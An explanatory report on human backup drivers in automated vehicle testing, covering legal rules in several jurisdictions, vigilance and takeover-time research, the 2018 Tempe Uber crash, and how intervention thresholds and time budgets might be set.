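Germany is stricter about prototypes than about finished vehicles. Its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, allows approved vehicles to run without a driver in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" is available. This person can work in a control room and can switch the vehicle off or authorise a manoeuvre. Under the Act, testing a vehicle that is still in development requires a permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority and constant monitoring. If the vehicle is meant to drive without a human, the technical supervisor must monitor it on site.

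A 2018 executive order in Arizona let companies test vehicles without anyone on board if they certified to the state that the vehicle could obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Legislators put similar rules into statute in 2021. Texas has allowed vehicles without a human on board since 2017, and in 2025 it passed a law requiring companies to get state authorisation before operating commercially without a human driver.

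New York's 2017 testing law required a licensed person to be in the vehicle throughout. Waymo's first New York City testing permit, issued in August 2025, covered up to eight cars, each with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Only legislators could change the law's requirement, however well the cars drove.

In China, city rules matter as well as national ones. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations allow fully automated vehicles to operate without a human driver, but only in areas and on roads that the traffic police designate. Japan changed its Road Traffic Act in April 2023 to allow driverless Level 4 services. The operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor, who can monitor the vehicle remotely.

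| Jurisdiction and rule | Where the human must be | Who gives permission | What ends the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, testing rules of 2026 | In the driver's seat | State DMV | Supervised miles, a safety case and a driverless permit |
| Great Britain, supervised trials | In the vehicle or outside it, able to resume control | No permit needed | Approval under the pilot scheme |
| London, private hire licence | In the driver's seat | Transport for London | A passenger permit under the pilot scheme, with local consent |
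| Germany, law of 2021 | On site during development tests; a control room is enough for an approved vehicle | Federal authority, plus approval of the operating area for finished vehicles | Approval of the finished vehicle |
| Arizona, order of 2018 and law of 2021 | No human required for a qualifying vehicle | Company certifies to the state | Company's own certification |
| Texas, laws of 2017 and 2025 | No human required for a qualifying vehicle | State authorisation for driverless commercial operation | State authorisation, for commercial operation |
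| New York, testing law of 2017 | In the vehicle | State, with a city permit in New York City | A change in the law |
| Shenzhen, regulations of 2022 | No driver required for a fully automated vehicle | City authorities | Designation of the roads and areas |
| Japan, law of 2023 | Supervisor may be remote in a Level 4 service | Prefecture's public safety commission | Permit for the service |

The table includes rules for both prototypes and services, which countries divide differently. Germany and California both require somebody close to an immature vehicle and relax the requirement once an authority has examined the evidence. Arizona leaves the first judgement to the company, which knows its vehicle best but also gains most from removing the driver. A driverless car in San Francisco must therefore have passed a regulator's review before operating without a driver, while one in Arizona need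 not have, even if its software is equally good.

### Remote drivers and people in the passenger seat

Before a remote driver can supervise a British trial, the organisation running it must satisfy itself that remote control is as safe as having a driver inside the vehicle, and must plan for network delays and lost connections. If the video and the brake command together take half a second to travel, the time available in the crosswalk example falls from 1.8 seconds to 1.3.

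The same arrangement would not count as supervised testing in California, because a test driver must be physically in the vehicle. A company that relied on a remote driver would need a driverless permit. Each remote driver also needs a permit and must meet the same driving-record standards as a test driver. A remote assistant, who advises the system without driving, needs training and a valid licence but does not have to meet those driving-record standards. Both must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path.

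Britain's pilot scheme is stricter and allows remote assistance only as advice. Assessors also check the quality of the communication link and what happens if it fails. A remote driver who watches the road, ready to brake, could therefore lawfully supervise a British trial but would make the vehicle ineligible for a British pilot.

Texas law did not require a human in Tesla's Austin robotaxis and gave no special status to the passenger-seat monitors the company chose to put there. In California, such a monitor would count as a test driver only if the passenger seat had controls for the whole driving task, such as its own steering wheel and pedals, which would make it a driver's seat under the state's definition. The monitor would not count as a passenger either, because the state's definition excludes anyone who monitors the vehicle. A company that wanted to test with a monitor in an ordinary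 passenger seat would therefore need a driverless permit.

Britain's 2023 code normally uses "safety driver" to mean a person who can control the vehicle's speed and direction. On a public road, someone monitoring the vehicle with only a stop button would probably not qualify. Off public roads, the code accepts an emergency stop as the minimum control if the vehicle's top speed is 15 mph, a speed at which stopping is usually safe.

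These distinctions also matter when comparing test results. A company can truthfully say that nobody is in the driver's seat when a person is monitoring the car from the passenger seat, and a remote driver may be supervising a car that looks empty. In both cases, a human may still be able to prevent a crash.

### When a person returns to the seat

Even after a company removes its backup drivers, California's 2026 rules let the DMV require a test driver or support staff on board "under certain conditions". It could require one at night, for instance, if the company's cars had trouble detecting pedestrians in the dark. The DMV can also reduce the fleet, the area or the hours of operation. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has fixed the problem.

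The DMV normally gives 15 days' notice before it suspends or revokes a permit. It must act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning that severe injury is substantially likely unless it acts before an investigation is complete. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her as it pulled over. The DMV used its older powers to suspend Cruise's driverless permits, but Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver.

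The new rules give the DMV more flexible powers, which may make it more willing to intervene. A regulator that can only suspend a company may hesitate to act on a problem that affects one type of road or weather. Requiring a person in the driver's seat lets the company keep collecting data from supervised driving while it works on a fix.

A company can also put a person back in the driver's seat without an order from a regulator. Aurora, a developer of automated trucks, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. In May, its chief executive, Chris Urmson, announced that an observer would sit there. Paccar, which makes the trucks, had asked for this because they contained prototype parts. Urmson said that Aurora did not need the observer to operate safely and that the automated driving system would remain responsible for all the driving.

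Whether Aurora's observer was a backup driver depends on what the observer could and would do in an emergency. From outside, the truck looked like any supervised test vehicle. According to Aurora, its software had not become worse between April and May, so the occupied seat reflected a manufacturer's caution rather than a change in how the truck drove. A count of driverless miles would still have stopped rising on the day the observer moved into the seat.

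### What "immediately" and "if necessary" leave open

Neither California's 2026 regulations nor the 2023 British code sets a numerical threshold for when the backup driver must take over, such as a minimum distance from a pedestrian, a time before a predicted collision or a speed. California requires the test driver to supervise the vehicle and drive "as needed". Under the British code, the driver should override the system "if necessary" and anticipate when that will be.

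California's rules set braking thresholds for when a company must file a report. A company must report an event if its automated driving system brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the vehicle by at least 3 metres per second. This applies only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph (about 56 km/h). The report must include what the system identified as the reason for braking, how far away the object was and how fast the vehicle was approaching it.

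These figures could not serve as instructions to the driver, because they describe braking that the software has already done. If the software misses a pedestrian and never brakes, there is no automated braking event to report, even though this is when the driver needs to step in. California separately requires companies to report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure, but that requirement does not specify how early the driver should have taken over.

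Lawmakers have good reasons to avoid a single number. A gap of two metres may be ordinary when passing a parked car but dangerous when passing a child on a bicycle. A driver who had to wait for a legal limit might also intervene too late. But "if necessary" gives little guidance to the driver in the crosswalk example, who is 30 metres away and unsure whether to brake. California requires companies to teach their drivers what the system can and cannot do, and the British code recommends training drivers in the situations where they may need to intervene. Each company decides what to teach, so two companies testing on the same street can tell their drivers to brake at different moments.

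## Can a person watching an automated car respond in time?

People who are watching the road can usually take control of a car within a few seconds. It is harder to keep watching for hours while the car drives well by itself. Most measurements of response time also begin with an alarm, which a backup driver often does not get.

### Why watching is harder than driving

An ordinary driver gets constant feedback. If their attention wanders, the car drifts towards the lane marking and they correct it. A backup driver can daydream for ten minutes without consequence, as long as the software makes no mistake in that time. *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* (2020), a blog post by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, calls backup driving "an exceptionally boring job" when things go well. The backup driver must still know what the car should do next, notice when it does something else,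 and avoid making matters worse when they take over.

Psychologists began studying this problem in the 1940s, after radar operators missed signals on their screens. In 1948 Norman Mackworth reported experiments in which people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and reporting the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. A road has more to look at than a dial, so these percentages do not apply to test cars. But most of the decline came within the first hour, well before the end of a normal shift.

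The pattern of a machine's failures also affects how well people watch it. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants in a simulated cockpit steered and managed fuel by hand while watching for failures in an automated system that monitored the engine gauges. They caught 82% of the failures when the system's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. When checking the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. A backup driver who also has to take notes or operate a screen is closer to the participants with several tasks than to those with only one.

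The US National Transportation Safety Board drew on this research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The report uses the term "automation complacency" for poor monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system rarely fails. People are more likely to miss a system's failures when those failures are rare, so a developer that improves its software makes the backup driver's job harder.

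People can come to trust an automated car within an afternoon. In *Do you trust me?* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023), 36 people spent about two hours on public roads in a car that appeared to drive itself, but an experimenter in the back seat was steering. On a test track afterwards, the car ahead moved aside or braked to reveal a cardboard box in the lane. The test car was travelling at about 45 mph and began to brake or swerve about 78 metres from the box. Only two participants intervened, and about a third reached for the steering wheel.

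The participants were right not to intervene, because the car avoided the box. They were ordinary drivers, and the researchers had told them they did not need to watch the road in this mode. A backup driver is told to watch the road, but may spend months in a car that nearly always avoids obstacles.

### How long a takeover takes

California's early test reports gave researchers their first large set of response times from real test cars. In 2016, Vinayak Dixit, Sai Chand and Divya Nair analysed the first of these reports and found that test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to take control. Response times were longer where the cars had covered more automated miles. The researchers suggested that drivers had come to trust the cars more, although other differences between the companies and their routes might also explain the correlation.

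*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles published between 2010 and 2025. It measured takeover time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of its travel.

| Evidence | Cases | Range of means | Overall mean |
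|---|---|---|---|
| Test reports from four manufacturers, analysed in 2019 | 1,143 takeovers | 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, by manufacturer | 1.14 seconds |
| Published experiments, analysed in 2019 | 520 takeover cases | 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, by study | 2.72 seconds |

Liang and colleagues see the gap between the two sets as a sign that people respond differently in real cars and in simulators. The gap could also reflect differences between the drivers, since test drivers are trained and are supposed to watch the road, whereas participants in experiments are often reading or talking on the phone when the alarm sounds. The manufacturers also supplied their own figures, and a company that starts timing later will report shorter response times.

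An average response time is a poor guide to whether a driver will be fast enough in a particular case. In one of the experiments reviewed, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Individual times in heavy traffic varied by more than a second around the average, so a system that allowed exactly 3.52 seconds would leave many drivers short of time. Response times usually have a distribution with a long tail of slow responses. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) cite times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for takeovers that are not urgent.

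Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when a request to take over gives drivers more time than they need, but get worse if the request comes much too early. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it.

The danger may also keep growing after the driver's first input. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of ordinary drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems on real roads, and analysed 6,206 in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, it reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover on average.

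The drivers may not have created this danger, since a gap that is already closing keeps closing until the brakes take effect. But even when a test driver responds within 0.83 seconds, another second or more may pass before the car becomes safer.

### When no alarm sounds

Experiments that measure response time from the moment an alarm sounds leave out the time a driver would need to notice the problem without one. A driver who takes four seconds to realise that the car has not detected a cyclist, and one more second to brake, has responded in five seconds. If an alarm had sounded at the start, the same driver might have needed only one or two.

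Backup drivers have a longer task when the software does not detect that it is failing, because they must notice the problem as well as respond to it. Ordinary drivers often act on their own judgement. When drivers in Wang and Zhou's recordings took over by braking or steering, 65.6% began before the system had switched off. Because these drivers noticed something and acted, the recordings cannot show how long other drivers would have taken to notice the same thing, or how many never did.

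Some drivers do not intervene even when they are looking at the problem. Britten and colleagues cite studies of cars that required constant supervision, in which some participants hit an object although their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel. Plausibly, they expected the car to react and waited too long. This delay does not show up in measurements of how fast people can move a foot.

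### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. It was the first time an automated vehicle had killed a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person in the car.

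The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. It had been on public roads for about 39 minutes, and the software had driven for the last 19. The road was dry and had street lighting but no crosswalk where Herzberg crossed. NTSB investigators reconstructed the final seconds from the car's sensors and a camera facing the driver.

| Seconds before impact | What the automated driving system did | What the backup driver did |
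|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Looked down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Looked down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane | Looked down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Looked down |
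| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in its lane, and planned to steer round her | Looked down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an imminent collision and held back its brakes for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off | Turned the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

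The sensors had detected Herzberg early enough, but the software did not correctly predict her path. A person walking steadily across three lanes is easy to predict from a few positions, but each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object with only one. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

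Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. Whenever avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the system waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver at the start of that second. If braking within its limit still could not prevent the collision after the delay, the system sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking as hard as it could to reduce the force of the impact.

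The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

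Vasquez, the remaining safeguard, had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the first lap. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no input from her.

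The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to brake. That is longer than the average takeover times in test reports, but those times mostly exclude the time needed to notice a problem. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That seems right given the lighting and the clear view, although not every attentive driver would necessarily have succeeded.

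The crash also shows that timing responses from an alarm can be misleading. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and Vasquez turned the wheel 0.18 seconds later. Measured from the alert, as is usual, her response would be among the fastest on record, but she had already looked up and was probably reacting to what she saw.

### How Uber supervised its drivers

When Vasquez began her training, Uber put two people in each car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road. The other, whose job Vasquez was first training for, sat beside them with a laptop, checked the car's path and noted unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two jobs after installing a tablet that made note-taking simpler. With one person per car, it could put more cars on the road.

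A simpler screen did not make up for removing the second person from the car. The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining driver more to do, including occasionally looking away from the road to use the tablet. It also removed someone who might have seen a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

Uber banned phones and required drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. A camera in every car recorded the driver, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors still found 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record, and Uber had given her a performance award for the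 last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

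Vasquez was watching a television show, which NTSB called deliberate behaviour, so Tempe is poor evidence of how well a conscientious backup driver can perform. It is much better evidence about employers, because Uber depended on its drivers to stay attentive but rarely checked whether they did. A post from Koopman's blog, *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*, argues that the software's mistakes are beside the point. Companies test prototypes to find defects, and they employ safety drivers because they expect to find some.

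Uber soon reached a settlement with Herzberg's family. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona law journal, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated felony", which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. The law journal article asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. This objection has some force where software fails without warning, but it is less convincing in this case because Vasquez's own choice had used up most of the time she had to respond.

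### Selection, training and practice

California already requires companies to train test drivers and exclude people with bad driving records. SAE's industry guide to testing prototypes, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (J3018), goes further on training and recommends pairing novices with experienced testers so that they learn how to react in various situations. Managers should also tell testers about software and hardware updates that affect how the vehicle performs, because a driver's sense of what the car normally does may be out of date after an update. If the new version brakes later at crosswalks, an experienced driver may take over needlessly, or may get used to late braking and miss a real failure.

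The testing guide J3018 (SAE, 2019) covers only vehicles with a test driver on board and leaves out remote supervision.

Uber's training was fairly thorough. NTSB describes a course of at least three weeks, with written and driving tests and closed-track exercises in which motorised dummies simulated jaywalking pedestrians. Vasquez passed the course and had completed the Tempe route 73 times in automated mode. NTSB ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. Training can teach a driver how to take over, but a driver who passes the tests may still be inattentive on a routine drive months later.

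Practice with injected faults may help backup drivers respond in time. On a test track, a company can make a car ignore a dummy or drift towards a barrier without telling the driver when it will happen. The driver practises recognising a failure without an alarm, and the company can measure how long this takes. The 1993 cockpit experiment offers some indirect support, since people monitored a system better when its reliability varied. But drivers expect surprises on a test track, so they are more alert than they would be on a quiet public road. Injecting dangerous faults in real traffic would be more realistic, but it would put the public at risk.

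### Shorter shifts, second people and cameras

Before the crash, Uber's drivers could drive for up to 4.5 hours without a break. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a required break after two. Koopman's post *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* argues that even two hours may be too long. It says that decades of research suggest people supervising automation may need shifts of only about 30 minutes, and that a company that prefers two hours should have data showing that its drivers stay attentive.

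Mackworth's results support shorter shifts. Breaks help people whose attention fades, but they do not prevent phone use, and shift limits would probably not have saved Herzberg. Vasquez had been on public roads for only about 15 minutes when she looked away for 26.5 seconds, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

A second person makes this sort of behaviour harder to hide. AVSC recommends one for early-stage testing, and Uber returned to two people per car after the crash. If each person independently missed one hazard in 20, both would miss only one in 400. Real crews are less reliable than this because both people can get bored or be absorbed in the same conversation. A co-driver studying a laptop may not see the hazard, and one who sees it may only have time to shout. NTSB's case for a second person is convincing, but it is based on reasoning about redundancy rather than a comparison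 of crash rates.

The second person is more useful if they have a control. In the trial described in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024), the backup driver watched from the front while a supervisor in the back seat monitored the software and could trigger an emergency stop. The researchers also programmed the car to brake very cautiously, which gave both people more time to react. A commercial developer has less freedom to do this because it needs to learn how its car will brake in normal service.

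Uber's other main change, and the one that addressed Vasquez's behaviour most directly, was a camera that tracked the driver's gaze. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the device sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. It would very likely have caught Vasquez, who looked away seven times, for at least three seconds each time, in roughly the last three minutes.

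Gaze is an imperfect measure of attention. A camera cannot easily detect that a driver who is looking ahead is thinking about something else, and it would have classed the participants who had their eyes on the road when they hit objects as attentive. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) describes a system that assesses whether the driver is paying attention to important objects near the vehicle. That is closer to what a company needs to know, although the system does not detect fatigue or drowsiness.

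A driver who reacts in time also needs an override that works. *PAS 1881:2026* (2026), a specification from BSI, the UK's national standards body, sets requirements for the safety cases of automated vehicle trials. It requires companies to show that the driver can rely on the override, both in an emergency and when taking over early as a precaution. It covers trials in which a safety driver inside the vehicle monitors it continuously and can intervene immediately, so it excludes the remote supervisors that the UK government's code allows. BSI also publishes PAS 1884, a guide on safety operators.

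### Evidence about the driver and the car together

A company can adopt all these measures and still not know whether its tests are safe. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose that it should have to make a case covering three points:

- The supervisor is alert and responds to failures in time.
- The supervisor's response deals with the failure adequately.
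- The vehicle fails in ways, and at a rate, that a human can supervise effectively.

The third condition means that a company cannot assess the driver separately from the car. Even a perfectly attentive driver may not be able to correct a car that suddenly swerves towards oncoming traffic, though they could easily correct one that drifts slowly out of its lane. A company could meet this condition by limiting the car's speed or how sharply it can steer, which would give the driver more time to respond.

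Koopman and Osyk treat the driver and the car as one system. The driver can miss a larger share of failures as they become rarer, so better software does not always make a test safer.

Suppose a prototype fails dangerously once every 1,000 miles and its alert driver misses one failure in 1,000. The public then faces one uncaught failure every million miles. A later version fails only once every 10,000 miles, but its bored driver misses one failure in 50. An uncaught failure now happens every 500,000 miles, so the test is twice as dangerous even though the software fails a tenth as often. If the software eventually fails only once every 10 million miles, the test is much safer than with either earlier version, even if the driver misses half the failures. This invented example shows why a company should not relax supervision just because its cars have begun to drive well.

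The most useful evidence would be a count of the failures that drivers missed. Companies have long reported how often drivers took over, but Koopman argues in a post that the dangerous events are the ones where a driver should have taken over and did not. A company could search its recordings for near misses, such as a car passing too close to a cyclist while the driver did nothing, and for times the car ran a stop sign and the driver did not intervene, even if no one was nearby. The company would have to define a near miss in advance, and the definition would depend on the situation, because passing two feet from a cyclist is much more dangerous at 40 mph than at walking pace.

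The post recommends measuring drivers' attention throughout a shift and the share of takeovers in which they did the right thing, and recording any occasion when the car did not respond to an override. A company should not count a takeover as a success if the driver avoided a crash only by luck, for example by swerving into another lane without checking the blind spot. UC Davis' *Safety Metrics*, which describes a research project on automated trucks, proposes similar measures, including the rate of successful takeovers and the number of alerts operators fail to acknowledge.

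Collecting enough of this evidence can take a very long time. The prototype in the earlier example fails dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and its driver must miss no more than about one failure in 130. To show with 95% confidence that its drivers are that reliable, a company would need to record about 390 dangerous failures in a row without a miss, which would take about 3.9 million miles. The 50,000 supervised miles that California requires for a light vehicle would produce only about five such failures.

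Tests with deliberately injected faults can produce hundreds of failures without endangering the public, and cameras can show whether drivers are as attentive on the road as they were on the track. Together they would give a regulator much more evidence than a training certificate and a clean driving record, though neither fully replaces observing real failures.

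## How is it decided when the backup driver should take over?

The backup driver usually decides when to take over, based on training, a briefing and the company's attitude to risk. AVSC's best practice and the California and UK rules set no minimum distance or time below which the driver must take over.

A company can make it easier to judge when the backup driver should take over by defining an intervention threshold, the condition at which the driver should act. The threshold may be a feeling, a situation on a list, a measurement, the edge of the operational design domain or an alarm, and one test can use several of these.

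### Unease, lists and alarms

The simplest threshold is the driver's own unease. For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 backup drivers from eight companies in China. One driver's manager always told drivers to take over promptly if anything felt wrong, and not to explore the car's limits. This instruction covers hazards that the test's planners did not foresee. But a manager who watches the recording cannot tell whether the driver followed the instruction, because only the driver knows when the unease began.

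Drivers may become uneasy when a system closes on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than a human driver would. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of how people brake behind another vehicle, then compared it with what driver-assistance systems did just before ordinary drivers took over. They measured "looming", the closing speed divided by the gap. A car closing at 5 metres per second on a vehicle 50 metres ahead has a looming of 0.1 per second. A takeover became more likely when looming rose above the level the model predicted for a human driver. Each extra 0.01 per second raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%.

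This suggests that people take over when a car brakes later than they would have. The effect is modest. Adding it to a model that already included speed and looming raised the model's predictive score only from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

AVSC recommends that managers also give the crew a list of the system's known limitations and go through it before testing, at least once a day. The same briefing should cover software changes, and crews should hear about roadworks on the route and recurring faults that engineers have not yet fixed. After the trip, the crew report any new problems, which go on the list for later shifts. AVSC wants drivers to use this knowledge to take control before a situation becomes unsafe.

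A list only helps if the driver can apply it in time. One of the Chinese drivers had learned in training that the car's radar often missed low objects, but found this hard to act on when an obstacle suddenly appeared, and fully absorbed the lesson only after a fright.

Drivers also need to know which alarming behaviour is planned. In every participant's first run at Alcalá, the car drove past the crosswalk without stopping, which would have given a backup driver who had not read the plan good reason to brake. Izquierdo and colleagues included this run so that participants would believe the car might not yield to them. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, which describes the same crosswalk, reports that the pedestrian turned to watch but did not cross.

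Some companies write down when to stop a run but keep the details private. TRL's *Smart Mobility Living Lab Shared Research Programme* (2019) is a public safety case for trials of an automated minibus in Greenwich, London. A safety driver, a software engineer and a steward on board would decide when to suspend or abort a run using "predefined abort criteria". The public version does not list the criteria, so readers cannot tell whether they included a distance or time threshold.

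TRL also required the crew to pause the trial if the vehicle left its operational design domain, and to check the conditions before continuing. With this kind of threshold, the driver does not have to judge how well the software is performing. It works well for a boundary on a map but less well for weather, because somebody still has to decide when rain has become too heavy.

Alarms are the clearest threshold for taking over, but they cover only the problems the system detects. The UK government asks for an audible warning when the technology malfunctions. It also wants drivers to have "sufficient notice" before they resume control, but doesn't specify how many seconds. Liang and colleagues propose calculating the notice for each situation by predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer.

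Some test cars never signal the backup driver to take over. The Level 4 cars that Chu and colleagues describe instead tried to reach a safe state by themselves, for example by pulling over, and the backup driver had to decide whether that would work.

### Why a single number is hard to choose

A company could set a minimum time to collision, below which the backup driver should take over. Wang and Zhou treat anything below 2.5 seconds as a low margin. The Alcalá experiment shows what would happen if a backup driver used 2.5 seconds as the threshold and counted the crosswalk as the obstacle.

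At 30 km/h, a car reaches the 2.5-second limit 20.8 metres from the crosswalk. In the late-braking runs, the software began to brake at 20 metres, so a driver who followed the limit exactly would have taken over in every run, a tenth of a second before the software braked. The early-braking runs would have reached the limit too. Time to collision is calculated without accounting for braking, so it keeps falling as a car rolls to a normal stop. In these runs, it would have dropped below 2.5 seconds about 11 metres from the crosswalk, when the car had already slowed to about 16 km/h.

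A better measure is the braking the car would need to stop in time. For a car travelling at speed *v* with a distance *d* left, this is *v*²/(2*d*). It stays constant during a steady stop, at about 0.9 metres per second squared in the early-braking runs and 1.7 in the late-braking ones. If the software failed to brake, it would rise to 3.5 with 10 metres left.

A limit of 3 would therefore not trigger an intervention in either kind of normal stop, and it would catch the failure at about 11.6 metres, leaving the driver only 0.8 seconds to apply the brakes. A lower limit would give the driver more time (1.5 seconds at a limit of 2), but it would also cause more needless interventions if the software sometimes braked slightly late.

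A driver watching a pedestrian cannot also calculate the required braking, so a computer would have to do it and sound an alarm. If the computer used the same sensor data as the automated driving system, both could miss the same hazard. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which a car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible on video, but the recorded data omitted it, showed it late or did not match it.

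Limits on the car's position have other exceptions. A driver can easily see a wheel touch a lane marking, but the car may need to cross the marking to give a cyclist room. Limits on speed are simpler because the driver can read the speed on the dashboard.

A low speed also makes the exact intervention threshold less important. TRL chose a route of under a mile with a 5 mph limit throughout. At that speed, a vehicle that brakes hard can stop in less than half a metre. Even if the driver took two seconds to respond, the minibus would travel less than 5 metres before stopping.

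Ordinary drivers tend to take over long before a collision is close. Wang and Zhou measured the lowest time to collision in the five seconds before each takeover from a driver-assistance system. In half of the cases they could measure, it was at least 12.8 seconds. Many of those drivers probably took over because the car followed too closely for their taste or braked in a way they disliked. A backup driver who took over as readily would be safe, but the developer would learn little about how the software handles a closing gap.

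### How much time the driver has

A threshold is useful only if the driver can still prevent harm after reaching it. The time budget depends on four quantities:

- *v*, the car's speed
- *D*, the distance from the stopping point at which the car should have begun to brake
- *t*, the human delay, from the moment the car should have braked until the driver has the brakes on
- *b*, how hard the car slows once the driver brakes.

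During the delay, the car travels *v* × *t*. It then needs another *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. The driver can stop in time if these two distances fit within *D*:

*v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *D*

Solving for the delay gives the longest time the driver can take:

*t* ≤ *D*/*v* − *v*/(2*b*)

The table applies this to the two braking points at Alcalá, 20 and 40 metres. It is only an illustration, and it assumes a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one.

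| Conditions | Time budget if the car should brake at 20 m | Time budget if the car should brake at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h, dry road | 1.8 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| 30 km/h, wet road | 1.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| 50 km/h, dry road | 0.4 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

The slowest manufacturer's backup drivers took 3.10 seconds on average to take over. At 30 km/h, that would be fast enough to stop the car in time if it should have started braking with 40 metres left, but not if it should have started with 20 metres left.

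The developer partly controls the time budget, because the software's normal braking determines *D*. If the car usually slows at a rate *a*, it has to begin braking at a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). Putting this into the formula gives:

*t* ≤ (*v*/2) × (1/*a* − 1/*b*)

A car that normally brakes gently starts braking early, so the driver can see early if it fails to do so. At 30 km/h, a car that normally brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared, half as hard as the driver could, would start braking only 10 metres from the crosswalk. If it didn't, the driver would have 0.6 seconds to notice and start braking. Hardly anyone could supervise this car at a crosswalk, even if it nearly always stopped. This calculation is one way to check whether a vehicle meets Koopman and Osyk's third condition, that a human can supervise its failures.

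A driver who misses the deadline should usually brake anyway. If the car is still doing 30 km/h 3 metres before the crosswalk, hard braking cuts its speed there to about 19 km/h, which gives a pedestrian a better chance of surviving. One of the Chinese drivers said they would take over even if they could not prevent the accident, which makes sense for braking. A late swerve is riskier, because the driver may not have time to check whether the next lane is clear.

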